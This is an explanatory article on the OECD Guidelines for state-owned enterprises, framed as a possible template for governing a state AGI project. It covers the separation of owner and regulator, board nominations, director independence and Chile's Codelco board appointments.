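# The OECD Guidelines on State-Owned Enterprises: Arm's-Length Ownership, Board Appointments and Their Fit for an AGI Project

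## What are the OECD Guidelines, and what problem do they address?

The OECD Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises are the main international standard for how a government should own a company. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly high-income market economies, issued them in 2005 and revised them in 2015 and 2024. Their advice amounts to arm's-length ownership, in which the state sets goals and chooses the board but does not run the company. A government that owned or controlled a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, would also have to decide how much to involve itself in management. The Guidelines are an obvious place to look for a template.

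### The company, its owner and its board

The current text is in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2025), which reproduces the 2024 edition. It defines a state-owned enterprise (SOE) as any undertaking that national law recognises as an enterprise and in which the state exercises ownership or control. This includes joint stock companies and limited liability companies, as well as a statutory corporation (a body with its own founding law) if a large part of its work is economic. Work is economic if it involves offering goods or services in a market and a private firm could, at least in principle, do it for profit. A state railway therefore qualifies even if it has no competitor, while a central bank normally does not, because its function belongs to general government. The state can also control a company without holding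 most of the shares, for instance through a golden share (a share or legal right that gives it powers out of proportion to its stake, such as a veto).

The OECD lists several reasons why governments own companies. A state-owned company may supply public goods more reliably than an agency or contractor would, or run a natural monopoly that a regulator could not handle well. The government may also have strategic aims, such as keeping an industry in national hands or propping up a failing company on which the wider economy depends. Many SOEs also have public policy objectives, which are goals in the public interest that the state sets for them in addition to financial performance. The OECD takes no position on whether a particular activity belongs in public or private hands, although it also asserts that market-led development allocates resources most effectively. A government that follows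 the Guidelines has to publish its reasons for owning each company and review them from time to time, but it remains free to keep the company.

The Guidelines use the term "ownership entity" for the part of the state that exercises the owner's rights, such as voting the state's shares. This may be a specialised agency, a coordinating agency, a ministry or a state-owned holding company. In some countries it is the line ministry, which makes policy for the sector in which the SOE works, such as energy or transport.

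The board sits below the owner and supervises management. In a one-tier system, a single board has both executive directors, who run the company from day to day, and non-executive directors, who do not. In a two-tier system, a supervisory board of non-executives, often including employee representatives, oversees a separate management board of executives. The OECD favours neither system, and uses "board" to mean the supervisory board where there are two. In both systems the chief executive answers to the board, which guides strategy, oversees risk and monitors management. The OECD also wants the board to have the power to appoint and remove the chief executive. This power matters because a board has little control over a chief executive whom only a minister can dismiss.

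### A long chain and weak discipline

In an ordinary private company, shareholders elect a board and the board hires managers. The managers may serve themselves at the shareholders' expense, which is the standard problem of corporate governance, but the chain of responsibility is short. In a state-owned enterprise, the chain is much longer. Citizens elect a legislature, the legislature holds the government to account, the government directs its ministries, a ministry or other ownership entity appoints the directors, and the directors supervise the managers.

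The OECD describes this as a complex chain of agents whose principals, the people they act for, are remote or hard to identify. Each agent in the chain may put other interests first. A minister may care about the next election, a ministry about the success of its own policy, and a manager about the size of the company. Citizens are the ultimate owners, but they cannot sell their shares when they dislike the results, and when they vote, they are also judging everything else the government does.

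Private managers also face two pressures from outside the chain. If a listed company does badly, its share price falls, and a buyer can acquire control cheaply and replace the management. If it does badly for long enough, it runs out of money and its creditors take over. State ownership can block both. A majority stake that the government will not sell rules out a hostile takeover, and lenders who expect the treasury to step in have less reason to refuse the next loan. The OECD says only that SOE managers "may" enjoy such protection. A partly privatised company with a market listing and no state guarantee is much more exposed than a ministry's wholly owned utility. The government also faces a difficulty as regulator, because enforcing rules against an SOE means bringing a case against another part of the same state.

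Two opposite failures can follow, and the first is political interference. Suppose a minister telephones the head of the state electricity company before an election and asks for a price freeze. The board learns of it later, the company makes a loss, and nobody can tell whether the managers ran it badly or did as they were told. The OECD associates such interference with unclear lines of responsibility, weak accountability and integrity, and lost efficiency.

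The other failure is passive ownership, in which the ministry doesn't interfere but also doesn't read the accounts or fill board seats. Managers who face no threat of takeover or bankruptcy and have no attentive owner can raise their own pay, give contracts to friends or stop trying. The OECD is concerned that distant ownership weakens the incentive to serve the enterprise and the public, and makes self-serving behaviour by insiders more likely.

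The obvious remedy for each failure makes the other worse. Rules that keep ministers away from the company also remove a check on its managers, and closer supervision gives ministers more chances to interfere. The two failures can also share a cause. In its annotations to the first chapter, the OECD observes that multiple, contradictory or unclear objectives can produce either a very passive owner or one that intervenes in matters it should leave to the company. This is plausible, because an owner that has never decided what a company is for cannot tell whether the company is succeeding, so it either stops asking or intervenes whenever something embarrasses it.

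Under the OECD Guidelines, the state should be an "informed and active owner" that votes its shares, takes part in nominating directors, sets targets and monitors results. It should then give the company full operational autonomy to meet those targets and refrain from intervening in management. It should redefine what it expects of the company openly, and only when the company's mission has fundamentally changed. The board takes broad mandates from the state and holds managers to them.

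All of this assumes that people can distinguish goals from management decisions. That is often easy, but the price freeze is a harder case. A minister could honestly present it as a policy of affordable electricity, while the board would see it as an instruction on how to price its product. The Guidelines deal with such cases mainly through procedure. A government that wants cheap electricity should assign that objective publicly and, where the objective amounts to a public service obligation, fund the net cost separately.

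### Legal status and contents

The Guidelines are an appendix to a Recommendation of the OECD Council, where member governments make decisions. They are not binding and do not override domestic law. Governments that have adhered to the Recommendation, whether OECD members or not, accept a recommendation to "take due account" of the Guidelines and promote their use. A non-member that wants to adhere must first be reviewed by the Working Party on State Ownership and Privatisation Practices, a forum the OECD set up in 2001 for officials from the bodies that own or oversee SOEs.

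The OECD calls the Guidelines outcomes-based, meaning they describe the results a government should reach and leave the method to each country. One text can therefore serve countries with one-tier or two-tier boards, and with or without a central ownership agency. This approach also leaves some provisions vague. For example, the Guidelines call for "an appropriate number" of independent directors, which doesn't settle whether a board with two complies. The OECD acknowledges that implementation still varies considerably between countries, and its Working Party concluded from this that the Guidelines should keep setting high aspirations.

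The OECD follows up on the Guidelines through country reviews, exchanges among officials and reports to the Council. The next report is due in 2029, five years after the latest revision, and later ones must follow at least every ten years. In its previous report, in 2021, the OECD found good progress among adhering countries, though it was assessing its own instrument.

The seven chapters cover the rationales for state ownership, the state's role as an owner, SOEs in the marketplace, the equitable treatment of shareholders and other investors, disclosure and accountability, the composition and responsibilities of boards, and sustainability. Each chapter opens with one general guideline, followed by more specific ones. Annotations in a second part explain the reasoning and give examples. The Guidelines rely on a companion standard, the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, for general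 company matters. Under the Guidelines, an SOE should be at least as accountable to the public as a listed company should be to its shareholders.

### The editions of 2005, 2015 and 2024

The first edition already contained the core of the model, which is that governments should stay out of day-to-day management, respect the independence of boards and let boards appoint and remove the chief executive. Its advice on organising ownership was tentative. A government could set up a coordinating entity or, preferably, centralise the ownership function. The OECD's *Corporate Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises*, an early volume that presented the Guidelines, also surveyed how member countries organised ownership, composed their boards and appointed chief executives.

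The Council replaced that edition on 8 July 2015. *Twenty Years of OECD Guidelines for State-Owned Enterprises*, a retrospective from GUBERNA, the Belgian institute for directors, describes the revision as an attempt to incorporate ten years of experience and respond to newer themes, including SOEs' international expansion. The two main changes on ownership were a new opening chapter, which asked governments to explain why they owned companies, and a recommendation that they use a single central ownership entity, with a coordinating body as the fallback. On boards, the 2015 text asked that independent directors have no material ties to the company, its management, other major shareholders or the ownership entity that could compromise their judgement.

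Work on the current edition began in 2022, and ministers adopted it on 3 May 2024 in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance* (2024). The new edition added the chapter on sustainability and strengthened the provisions on fair competition with private firms, but made only modest changes to the ownership rules. Under the Guidelines, governments should still centralise ownership, and those that cannot should now give the coordinating body a clear mandate to act for the whole of government.

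The stronger definition of independence is the more important change for boards. Under the 2024 wording, an independent director must be free of conflicting ties to the state itself, which explicitly excludes civil servants, public officials and elected officials. The director may take no pay from the company or its group beyond directorship fees. Under the 2015 wording, a government could arguably have counted an official from an unrelated ministry as independent, since that person had no link to the ownership entity. Officials may still sit on SOE boards if the government nominates them on merit and conflict-of-interest rules apply to them, but they do not count as independent. However, the definition opens with "broadly speaking" and includes the caveat that the meaning of independence differs considerably between national laws and codes.

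### The size of the state-owned sector

The latest figures come from the OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2026* (2026), a survey of 58 economies published in October 2026. It includes the first analysis of a new global dataset. According to *La rentabilidad de las empresas estatales chinas sufrió un fuerte deterioro* (2026), an article on the report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the dataset covers 33,800 companies, which held USD 141 trillion in assets and employed 43 million people in 2024.

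Press accounts differ on how the USD 141 trillion in SOE assets compares with GDP. ABC Color equates it to 126% of the combined GDP of the countries covered. Thời báo Tài chính Việt Nam's *Doanh nghiệp nhà nước toàn cầu* (2026), which covers an OECD director's presentation of the report in Hanoi, gives 126% of world GDP. The Vietnamese version is probably right, because USD 141 trillion divided by 1.26 is about USD 112 trillion, close to world output in 2024. Either comparison makes the sector look larger than it is, because assets are a stock and GDP is a yearly flow. State banks also make up a large share of the total, because their loans count as assets. Financial companies hold 81% of all SOE assets in Asia outside China, according to the Vietnamese article.

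SOE employment is concentrated in China, which accounts for almost 26.5 million of the 43 million employees, more than three times the 7.4 million in all European SOEs, as ABC Color reports. China also has more than 17,000 SOEs, or 56% of the non-financial ones. SOEs are also significant employers in some rich economies with open markets, providing 16% of employment in Singapore, 7% in France and 6% in Norway.

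The sector has also grown. Over ten years the number of large non-financial SOEs rose from about 9,600 to more than 26,000, according to Thời báo Tài chính Việt Nam, though such a count can rise when existing SOEs expand as well as when states acquire new ones. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024) found 126 SOEs among the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, up from 34 in 2000.

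None of these totals is the number of companies the Guidelines cover. National definitions of an SOE differ so much that Arikan, Medina and Ruiz Casas (2026) applied a single definition to each company's ownership records for the dataset, a method they describe in *Building a global dataset on state‑owned enterprises*. According to ABC Color, that definition requires a state stake of at least 25%, whereas the Guidelines apply to companies the state controls. A firm in which the state holds 30% and a private family holds the rest would normally be in the dataset but not covered by the Guidelines, while a firm the state controls through a golden share and a 5% stake would be covered by the Guidelines but missing from the dataset.

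## How is the state's role as owner separated from its role as regulator?

A government that owns a railway or a telephone company usually also makes policy for that industry and regulates the other firms in it. Under Guideline III.A, the government should keep its ownership role clearly separate from any other role that may influence the company's market, particularly regulation and policy-making. The OECD reasons in its annotation that a state with all three roles is both a major player in the market and its arbitrator. The US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 over a similar conflict between the agency's roles of promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety.

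### One ministry with three roles

Suppose a Ministry of Communications owns NatTel, a phone company with 80% of the country's mobile customers. The ministry also caps the price of calls and decides which other firms get licences. NatTel pays the state a dividend of EUR 200 million a year, and it uses some of its profit from the cities to cover losses on its masts in remote villages.

A private firm now applies for a licence, and officials expect it to undercut NatTel and halve the dividend. A regulator should welcome lower prices, but granting the licence would also cost the state EUR 100 million a year, and the ministry might have to find another way to pay for the village masts. The ministry could refuse the licence and say that radio spectrum is scarce, and nobody outside could tell whether that was the real reason.

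To follow Guideline III.A, the government could move the shares to an ownership entity, give the licensing and pricing powers to a regulator, and leave the ministry with communications policy. The regulator would have no dividend to protect, so it could judge the application by its effect on phone users. The ownership entity could still argue that a new entrant would damage NatTel, but only as one interested party among several. If the regulator refused the licence, the applicant could go to court. Under Guideline III.B, competitors should be able to challenge the company and the state as its owner, without fear of retaliation from the officials who hold the shares.

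Price decisions would also change. The old ministry could raise the cap on call prices when the budget was short and lower it before an election. A separate regulator might instead work out what an efficient operator needs to charge, while the ownership entity set NatTel a target for its return on capital. Under Guideline III.F.4, that return should be comparable in the long run to what private competitors earn in similar conditions. If NatTel missed the target, the owner would have to look at NatTel's costs or management, because the owner could no longer raise call prices.

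The ministry would still decide which villages need coverage, but it would have to make this a public obligation and pay for it. If the masts cost EUR 60 million a year to run and bring in EUR 20 million, the net cost is EUR 40 million. If the ministry paid EUR 70 million, NatTel would have an extra EUR 30 million with which to undercut its rival in the cities. If it paid only EUR 10 million, NatTel would have to recover the remaining EUR 30 million from city customers, who could now switch to the rival. The OECD therefore wants separate accounts for such obligations where feasible, and payments that don't cover the company's inefficiency.

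The OECD applies the same logic to state bodies that are major customers or suppliers of an SOE. The department that buys phone services for government offices shouldn't own NatTel either. Officials may sit on NatTel's board, but under the OECD's annotation to Guideline II.C, those who do should take no part in regulatory decisions about it.

III.A refers to separate "functions" rather than separate ministries, so a government could put an ownership directorate and a regulatory directorate under the same minister and claim to comply. The OECD also tells governments to consider perceived conflicts of interest, which counts against this arrangement but doesn't clearly rule it out.

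### Who should hold the shares

Guideline II.D states the OECD's preference for a single ownership entity, and the annotation adds that this entity should be independent or under one minister. A central owner can employ finance and recruitment specialists whom a ministry with only two companies couldn't keep busy. If a government has only a coordinating body, that body should harmonise the various owners' actions so that companies don't receive contradictory instructions.

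Guideline II.E deals with the owner's competence and accountability. The OECD wants the ownership entity to have skilled staff and suggests giving it some control over its budget, which would help it recruit from the private sector. The entity should report on its own performance as an owner, cooperate with the state audit institution and answer, directly or indirectly, to a representative body such as the legislature. The OECD found that the ownership entities in Austria and Portugal are holding companies that finance themselves from the dividends of the companies they own. This makes them less dependent on the annual budget, but it can create another conflict because it gives them a reason to prefer monopoly profits.

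Countries have organised ownership in very different ways, as this table shows.

| Arrangement | Who appoints directors | Who regulates the companies | To whom the owner answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line ministries | The minister for each sector | Often the same ministry or an agency under it | Cabinet and legislature, ministry by ministry |
| Coordinating agency | Individual ministries, sometimes on the agency's nomination | Sector regulators or the ministries | Each ministry to the legislature, the agency to the government |
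| Central unit (Sweden) | The government nominates, the shareholders' meeting elects | Separate agencies, such as the Energy Markets Inspectorate | The government and, through it, parliament |
| Holding company (Singapore's Temasek) | Temasek votes its shares; the finance ministry appoints Temasek's own directors with the president's agreement | Statutory bodies, such as the Monetary Authority of Singapore | The Ministry of Finance, as shareholder |
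| Central ownership under party control (China's SASAC) | SASAC, but the Communist Party selects the heads of the most important companies | Other state agencies, such as the State Administration for Market Regulation | The State Council, under party leadership |

Separation is hardest where line ministries own the companies, as the OECD also concludes. Rasbash's *Rethinking Botswana's State Enterprise Model* describes ministries that make policy, influence regulation and supervise boards in the same sector. Botswana's transport ministry oversees both Air Botswana and the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates airlines. A governance assessment that Rasbash cites rated Air Botswana high-risk, but Botswana Power Corporation scored above 70 out of 100 in the same assessment, so ministerial ownership alone can't explain Air Botswana's rating.

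Sometimes the conflict arises within a state-owned company that both regulates a market and competes in it. BusinessWorld reports that the OECD called for a review of Philippine state firms whose regulatory and commercial functions overlap. The Philippine Amusement and Gaming Corporation, for instance, has both run casinos and licensed private ones. A new owner would not solve this problem unless the government also took away the company's licensing power.

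A coordinating agency is a smaller reform. It advises ministries and monitors SOEs, but the ministries keep their legal rights as owners, and the OECD acknowledges that a weak agency may make little difference. Ukraine still had dispersed ownership in the OECD's 2024 survey. The OECD (2026) later credited it with a new SOE law and ownership policy but still recommended stronger coordination. Other countries, including Brazil and Switzerland, divide ownership of each company between two ministries. Usually the finance ministry sets financial targets and a sector ministry sets policy priorities. This adds a second owner but does not remove the sector ministry's conflict of interest.

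Sweden is one of the few countries with a single central owner. The government manages its companies under a mandate from parliament, and its ownership policy covers board nomination, financial targets and public policy assignments. The policy's 2020 version made the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation the main owner. This moved companies out of their sector ministries, but their new ministry also made general business policy. Norway has a central portfolio too, though other ministries own the remaining companies.

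A holding company adds another board between ministers and the businesses. A Singaporean minister who wanted a favour from a Temasek company would have to go through Temasek's directors and then the company's, or bypass both and risk exposure. In *How the Return of the Shareholder State Affects Corporate Governance*, on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, the corporate lawyer Luther Lie calls Temasek one of the world's most successful examples of professionally managed state ownership. He credits the separation between political leaders and investment managers, but cites only his own newspaper column for this. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so nobody knows how well the separation would survive a change of government. Indonesia is now trying something similar with Danantara, a sovereign wealth fund that is to manage more than 1,000 SOEs.

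China set up the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) in 2003 to act as the state's shareholder. SASAC oversees the largest non-financial companies, while the Ministry of Finance has the main role in state financial institutions. Other agencies regulate prices and competition, so the arrangement formally resembles what the OECD recommends. But the Communist Party has authority over both the owner and the regulators. The heads of the most important companies also hold the same rank as a vice-minister, so a regulator may have to act against someone more senior than its own officials.

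Lie argues that strategic state ownership succeeds only when governments clearly separate their roles as shareholder and regulator. This claim is too strong if success means profit, because he also credits China with challenging the assumption that state ownership and commercial performance are incompatible. The claim is more convincing if success includes treating private rivals fairly.

### Competition with private firms

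Under the OECD's principle of competitive neutrality, no firm should have an undue advantage or disadvantage because of who owns it. State-owned enterprises should face the same tax, competition and bankruptcy laws as private firms, borrow on market terms and pay market prices for energy, land and data.

Equal laws aren't enough, because an SOE may still be able to borrow at a lower rate than its competitors. Lenders who expect the state to rescue NatTel might charge it 4% interest when its private rival pays 5.5%. On a debt of EUR 2 billion, that would save NatTel EUR 30 million a year, even if the government has never promised a rescue. The OECD advises governments to tell lenders that the state doesn't guarantee an SOE's debts, and to consider charging the company for the benefit. The charge seems more practical, since few lenders would believe such a statement about a company that serves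 80% of a country's phone users.

The rule on returns addresses a different distortion. Economists usually model a private firm as maximising profit and an SOE as maximising a mix of profit and social welfare, according to a PYMNTS article. An SOE that gives enough weight to welfare will accept lower profits and set lower prices. This helps its customers, but it can also drive out a more efficient rival whose shareholders expect a normal return. A return target makes that harder, but it also limits the SOE's ability to offer lower prices, which is one reason to have a state-owned competitor.

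Most governments report that their formal rules are neutral between SOEs and private firms. In the OECD's 2024 survey, 43 of 54 jurisdictions regulated the two in the same or a similar way, and 44 of 45 had no sectoral exemptions from competition law for commercial SOEs. Yet 74% reported that SOEs could receive indirect support, such as state guarantees on commercial debt, and 36% gave at least some of them special tax treatment. The 2026 survey used a broader question about exemptions from general laws. According to Thời báo Tài chính Việt Nam, only 57% of countries worldwide and 25% in Asia and the Pacific reported having no such exemptions.

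Company data also suggest that governments treat state and private firms less equally in practice than their rules imply. The OECD's *Quantifying the role of state enterprises in industrial subsidies* finds that state enterprises received relatively larger industrial subsidies than their private competitors. ABC Color reports that state miners had a median return on equity of 10%, against 7% for private ones, even though state enterprises across six sectors averaged less than other companies (4.7% against 6.7%). The OECD attributes the miners' lead partly to privileged access to reserves and state-granted licences, though it also mentions their larger scale.

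### One cabinet, cautious regulators and concentrated power

Even after a government divides the roles, the owner and the regulator often answer to the same cabinet. In the NatTel case, the finance minister wants the dividend and the communications minister wants the village masts. The prime minister could settle the matter by speaking privately to the regulator. Moving the shares to the finance ministry may even make the owner more eager to protect NatTel, because that ministry has to balance the budget.

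States usually separate the two roles by making the regulator independent by statute. Its heads serve fixed terms, it has its own income from licence fees, and it must publish reasons for its decisions. Sweden's constitution goes further and forbids ministers to decide how an agency applies the law in a particular case. Ministers can still apply pressure under such rules, but a minister who wants a different decision has to break the law or change it openly.

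Regulators may also hold back without any pressure. An official considering a case against another part of the state may expect to lose, or to need the other department's goodwill later. The OECD's 2024 survey cites studies which found that SOEs may get more lenient treatment in merger control and antitrust enforcement even where competition law fully applies to them. Courts can partly make up for this because a competitor can sue when the regulator won't. But litigation is slow, and a phone company may hesitate to sue a state that will decide on its next licence. The right to sue is most useful in countries with independent courts, where regulators are probably also more willing to act.

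Centralising ownership makes it easier for a corrupt faction to control every board, because it has to capture only one entity rather than, say, ten ministries. The OECD warns in its annotation to Guideline II.D that pooling corporate power is risky in countries with weak rule of law or high perceived corruption. It also cautions that holding companies may not suit countries where politicians can interfere in the holding company itself.

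South Africa has recently shelved its plan for a holding company and intends to set up a coordinating commission chaired by President Cyril Ramaphosa, according to Polity's *South Africa to establish new Commission to oversee State firms* (2026). A president can make ministries cooperate, but having him as chair also brings ownership decisions closer to top-level politics. Gibson (2026) reports in *Changing structures will not fix governance without changing behaviour* that the Institute of Directors in South Africa thinks reorganisation alone won't solve the problem.

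Legislative scrutiny is the OECD's main safeguard against a powerful central owner. Under the annotation to Guideline II.E, the ownership entity should give the legislature reliable figures on how it manages the companies, with closed hearings for confidential matters. Prior approval should be limited to significant transactions and significant changes in ownership policy or the size of the state sector. Parliament therefore learns of most decisions only after the owner has made them. Requiring approval for more decisions would give parliament more control, but it would also let members bargain over company decisions, which is the kind of interference the OECD wants to prevent. The safeguard is weakest where the governing party controls parliament as firmly as it controls the ownership entity. In such a country, dispersed ownership may protect better against capture, even though it makes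 the conflict between the state's roles as owner and regulator harder to remove.

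## How should directors be chosen and protected from politics?

Even if a government takes every regulatory power away from its ownership entity, it can still give the governing party control of a company by filling the board with loyalists. Guideline II.F.2 therefore makes the ownership entity responsible for transparent, merit-based nominations. Guidelines VI.B to VI.F cover who may sit on a board and why the board, rather than a minister, should choose the chief executive.

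### From a skills gap to a seat

The OECD's annotation to II.F.2 implies an order for nominating directors. Suppose a seat on the board of NatTel, the imaginary state phone company, will fall vacant next year. NatTel's directors first evaluate their own board, under the chair's oversight, and find that they have three accountants and nobody who understands network security. The chair takes this to the ownership entity, which writes a profile of the director it needs, based on that gap and the company's long-term strategy. The search for candidates comes after that. The order matters because a ministry that starts with a candidate can write the profile to fit that person.

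The ownership entity runs the search. The OECD suggests that it keep a database of qualified people, built through open competition, and use recruitment firms or international advertisements to reach candidates whom officials don't already know. A nomination committee or an outside commission can then draw up a shortlist. Someone also has to check the finalists' backgrounds, assets and other posts for conflicts of interest. The OECD doesn't specify who, but an outside commission seems better placed to do this than a ministry that already favours a candidate.

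The ownership entity nominates one finalist and publishes her background and expertise before the shareholders' meeting, where it votes the state's shares for her. If NatTel has private shareholders, they vote too. In state companies that hold no such meeting, the ownership entity appoints directors itself after the same steps. NatTel then discloses her qualifications, the selection process, her other posts and whether it classes her as independent. The board regularly evaluates itself and plans how to fix any problems it finds, with an external review at least every three years.

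The process is vulnerable because the ownership entity takes part in almost every step. The OECD wants to keep undue political influence out, but it says only that a nomination committee or outside commission "may be useful". A minister who controls the ownership entity could approve an honest profile, run an open search and then pick the one finalist who belongs to their own party. Much therefore depends on the Guidelines' limits on who can serve.

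### Who may sit on the board

Under Guideline VI.C, every director, including any public official on the board, needs qualifications relevant to the company's sector and business. The OECD lists business acumen, financial literacy and audit expertise among the core skills. It wants the criteria for the whole board and for each seat to be set before the search begins. All directors also have the same legal responsibilities, so a ministry official who approves an unlawful contract should face the same lawsuit as any other director who approves it.

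Guideline VI.D sets no figure for independent directors, but the OECD's annotation is slightly firmer, recommending that they be a sufficient counterweight to any state representatives. They should also be a majority on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts and internal controls.

The 2024 definition of independence rules out officials and anyone paid more than directors' fees. It also rules out anyone whose judgement could be compromised by a relationship with the company, its managers, another major shareholder, or an interest group with a direct stake in what the company does. The text joins its conditions on money and relationships with "or", so read literally, it could require only one of them. That can't be the intention, because a serving minister could then qualify by owning no shares.

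For NatTel, the definition excludes a sitting senator, a tax inspector from an unrelated ministry, a lawyer whose firm depends on NatTel's fees and an official of the phone workers' union. It also excludes an employee whom the workforce elects to the board, because NatTel pays her a salary. The OECD says, however, that employee directors are not in themselves a threat to a board's independence. Relatives of NatTel's executives are also excluded, but only by the annotation.

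The definition is less clear about people who are close to power but hold no office, such as a minister who left last month, a party donor or an adviser to the president's campaign. An ownership entity could exclude all three for conflicts of interest or treat them as independent, depending on how strictly it reads the definition.

Under Guideline VI.E, politicians who can materially influence a company's operating conditions should not serve on its board, even as non-independent directors. The OECD names heads of state and government, ministers, heads of regulatory agencies and their deputies. A member of parliament's energy committee would presumably also be barred from the board of the state electricity company, while a councillor from a distant town might not be.

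Former politicians of this kind should wait out a cooling-off period, a fixed time between leaving the post and joining a board. With a two-year period, a communications minister who resigned in March 2026 could join NatTel's board in March 2028. By then some of her allies would have moved on, and she would be less likely to be rewarded for favours she did the company in office. The period has to be set in advance, because a government that decides case by case can set it at zero for a friend. The OECD gives no minimum length, so a government could adopt a period of one month and claim to comply.

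Civil servants chosen on merit may serve as non-independent directors. They understand the owner's aims, but they depend on a minister for their careers. The OECD therefore warns against electing too many of them and against letting any carry political influence beyond the ownership role.

Under Guideline VI.F, it is good practice for the chair to be independent and separate from the chief executive. The chair's influence goes beyond a single vote. At a fully state-owned company, the chair is the main contact for the ownership entity, advises it on the skills the board lacks and oversees the board's self-evaluation. If the chair is the minister's ally, the minister can influence the company through the channel meant to keep him at a distance.

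### Why the board should choose the chief executive

Suppose NatTel's directors discover that the chief executive has hidden a large loss. If only the minister can dismiss the chief executive, the directors can complain or resign, but they can't correct the problem. The chief executive also has strong reason to put the minister's wishes ahead of the chair's. When the loss becomes public, the board can blame the minister for the appointment, and the minister can blame the board for poor supervision. Guideline VI.B gives boards the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive because, the OECD argues, boards without it find it hard to monitor management fully or take responsibility for results.

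The OECD allows a board to consult the ownership entity on the choice of chief executive, or to seek its agreement, provided the board remains responsible for the selection procedure. If the state insists on a decisive role, the board should still lead a competitive selection, and the chief executive's term should not follow the election calendar.

### Codelco's nine seats

Codelco, Chile's state copper company, shows how a government can write much of this into law. A 2009 reform, *Ley 20392* (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile), sought to professionalise its board and make it more independent of the government, according to Gestión's *Codelco evalúa reestructuración más amplia tras escándalo por cifras de producción*. The president appoints all nine board members to renewable four-year terms, but from different lists. President José Antonio Kast's four-year term, which began on 11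 March 2026, can serve as the example.

| Seats | Who proposes candidates | When the seats fall due under Kast |
|---|---|---|
| Three free choices | Nobody; the president chooses alone | May 2026 |
| One for copper workers | Their federation, with a list of five | May 2026 |
| One for supervisors | Their two associations jointly, with a list of five | May 2027, on the law's original cycle |
| Four shortlisted seats | The senior public appointments council, with a list of three for each seat | Two in May 2027, two in May 2029 |

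The shortlisted seats come closest to the OECD's process. Four-fifths of the council's members must approve each list, so a bare majority can't shortlist a candidate. The president fills these seats in pairs. He may reject a list once, but doing so also rejects the other list in the pair.

Diario Oficial's *Designa dos directores de la Corporación Nacional del Cobre de Chile* (2025), a decree in Chile's official gazette, gives the dates of one selection. On 7 October 2024, the mining ministry asked the civil service to begin. The council had approved a profile by 14 November, and applications opened the next day. On 7 March 2025, the council sent its lists to President Gabriel Boric, 67 days before the outgoing directors' terms ended. The law requires at least 60 days. He chose Alfredo Moreno and Tamara Agnic on 21 April, and they joined the board on 14 May.

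The government has some say before the lists reach the president. Servicio Civil's *Proceso de selección de Directores de la Corporación Nacional del Cobre* (2020) describes a round in which the council used the recruitment firm Kingsley Gate and met the board's chair, the outgoing directors, the mining minister and the finance ministry's chief adviser to refine the candidate profile. The profile sought complementary experience across the four seats in areas such as mining, finance and energy. Ministers can fairly tell a panel what the company needs, but they could also use the meeting to describe a person they have in mind.

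One president can fill all nine seats in a single term, even though the directors' terms are staggered. The president serves for four years, and every director in office on inauguration day has less than four years left, so each seat comes up before he leaves. Kast filled four seats within eleven weeks. Three were his free choices, and the fourth was the copper workers' seat, for which he picked Daniel Díaz from the federation's list, as Diario Oficial's *Designa a don Daniel Remigio Díaz Olguín como director* (2026) records. If appointments follow the original cycle, he will have filled seven seats by the end of May 2027 and all nine by May 2029.

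The president can choose freely for only three of the nine directors, but a shortlist can still let him pick someone who shares his politics. Suppose three in ten qualified candidates share his views and the council ignores politics. A list of three then has a 66% chance of including at least one sympathiser (1 − 0.7³). If he rejects the list and gets another, the chance of at least one sympathiser across the two lists is 88% (1 − 0.7⁶). The council therefore does more to guarantee competence than political balance.

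Longer terms would limit a president more. With nine-year terms and one vacancy a year, a four-year president would fill four of the nine seats, one short of a majority. But a poor director would also stay for nine years, and a new government might spend its whole term with a board chosen mostly by its opponents.

The voting rules give the president's three free choices extra weight. The board needs seven directors for a meeting and decides by a majority of those present, with the chair breaking ties. If one or two directors are absent, the president's three picks need only one more vote to win, provided one of them is chairing. They can also block a meeting by staying away together, since only six directors would remain. The four shortlisted directors can also block a meeting this way, and they make up the directors' committee, which has the powers that company law gives such committees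 at listed companies.

### Where Codelco falls short of the Guidelines

Chile's law bars sitting ministers, legislators, mayors and party officers from Codelco's board, as well as officials of the finance and mining ministries. In these respects it is stricter than Guideline VI.E. But its only cooling-off rule applies to election candidates in areas where Codelco operates, who must wait six months after the vote, so a finance minister could resign and become a director the next day.

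The president also names the chair. Diario Oficial's *Designa director y presidente de la Corporación Nacional del Cobre de Chile* (2026) records Kast's appointment of Bernardo Fontaine as director and chair from 27 May 2026. According to La Tercera's *Kast nombra a Bernardo Fontaine como nuevo presidente de Codelco*, Fontaine had advised Kast's campaign and helped design the new government's first 90 days. He held no ministerial post and belongs to no party, so he doesn't fit the categories in the OECD definition, but few people would call him independent of the president.

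Kast's other free choices were Luz Granier, a member of the National Renewal party and a former undersecretary, and Alejandro Canut de Bon, a lawyer who had worked for two mining companies. All three have relevant qualifications or experience, so there is no obvious cronyism, but the timing conflicts with the OECD's advice that appointments be independent of political cycles. The law set these three seats to expire in May 2010, two months after a new president took office, and the seats have followed the presidential cycle ever since. Chile lets each new government fill them early in its term and relies on the other six directors for continuity.

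The mining minister, Daniel Mas, also announced that the new directors would take office with a "special mandate" to investigate Codelco's production figures, as Cooperativa's *Bernardo Fontaine fue nombrado presidente del directorio de Codelco* (2026) reports. The figures deserved an investigation, but the OECD doesn't want individual directors to act for whoever appointed them. The minister could have asked the whole board to investigate.

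Codelco's board has the power to appoint the chief executive, as Guideline VI.B recommends. In June 2026 it named Jorge Gómez, the former head of the Collahuasi mine, to the post after Rubén Alvarado resigned, according to 24 Horas' *Codelco tiene nuevo presidente ejecutivo* (2026). The three directors Kast had freely chosen had only just joined the board and could not have outvoted the others. By mid-2027 he could have filled seven of the board's seats.

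### Removal

A selection panel decides who joins a board, but the threat of dismissal affects what directors do once they are there. Suppose NatTel's new security expert opposes a price freeze that the minister wants before an election. If the minister can dismiss her immediately and without a reason, she has to choose between her judgement and her seat, however carefully the panel chose her. Her colleagues will see that they face the same risk, and strong candidates may stop applying. Requiring her successor to come through the same panel helps, because the minister couldn't replace her with a friend, but the threat would still work on any director who wanted to stay.

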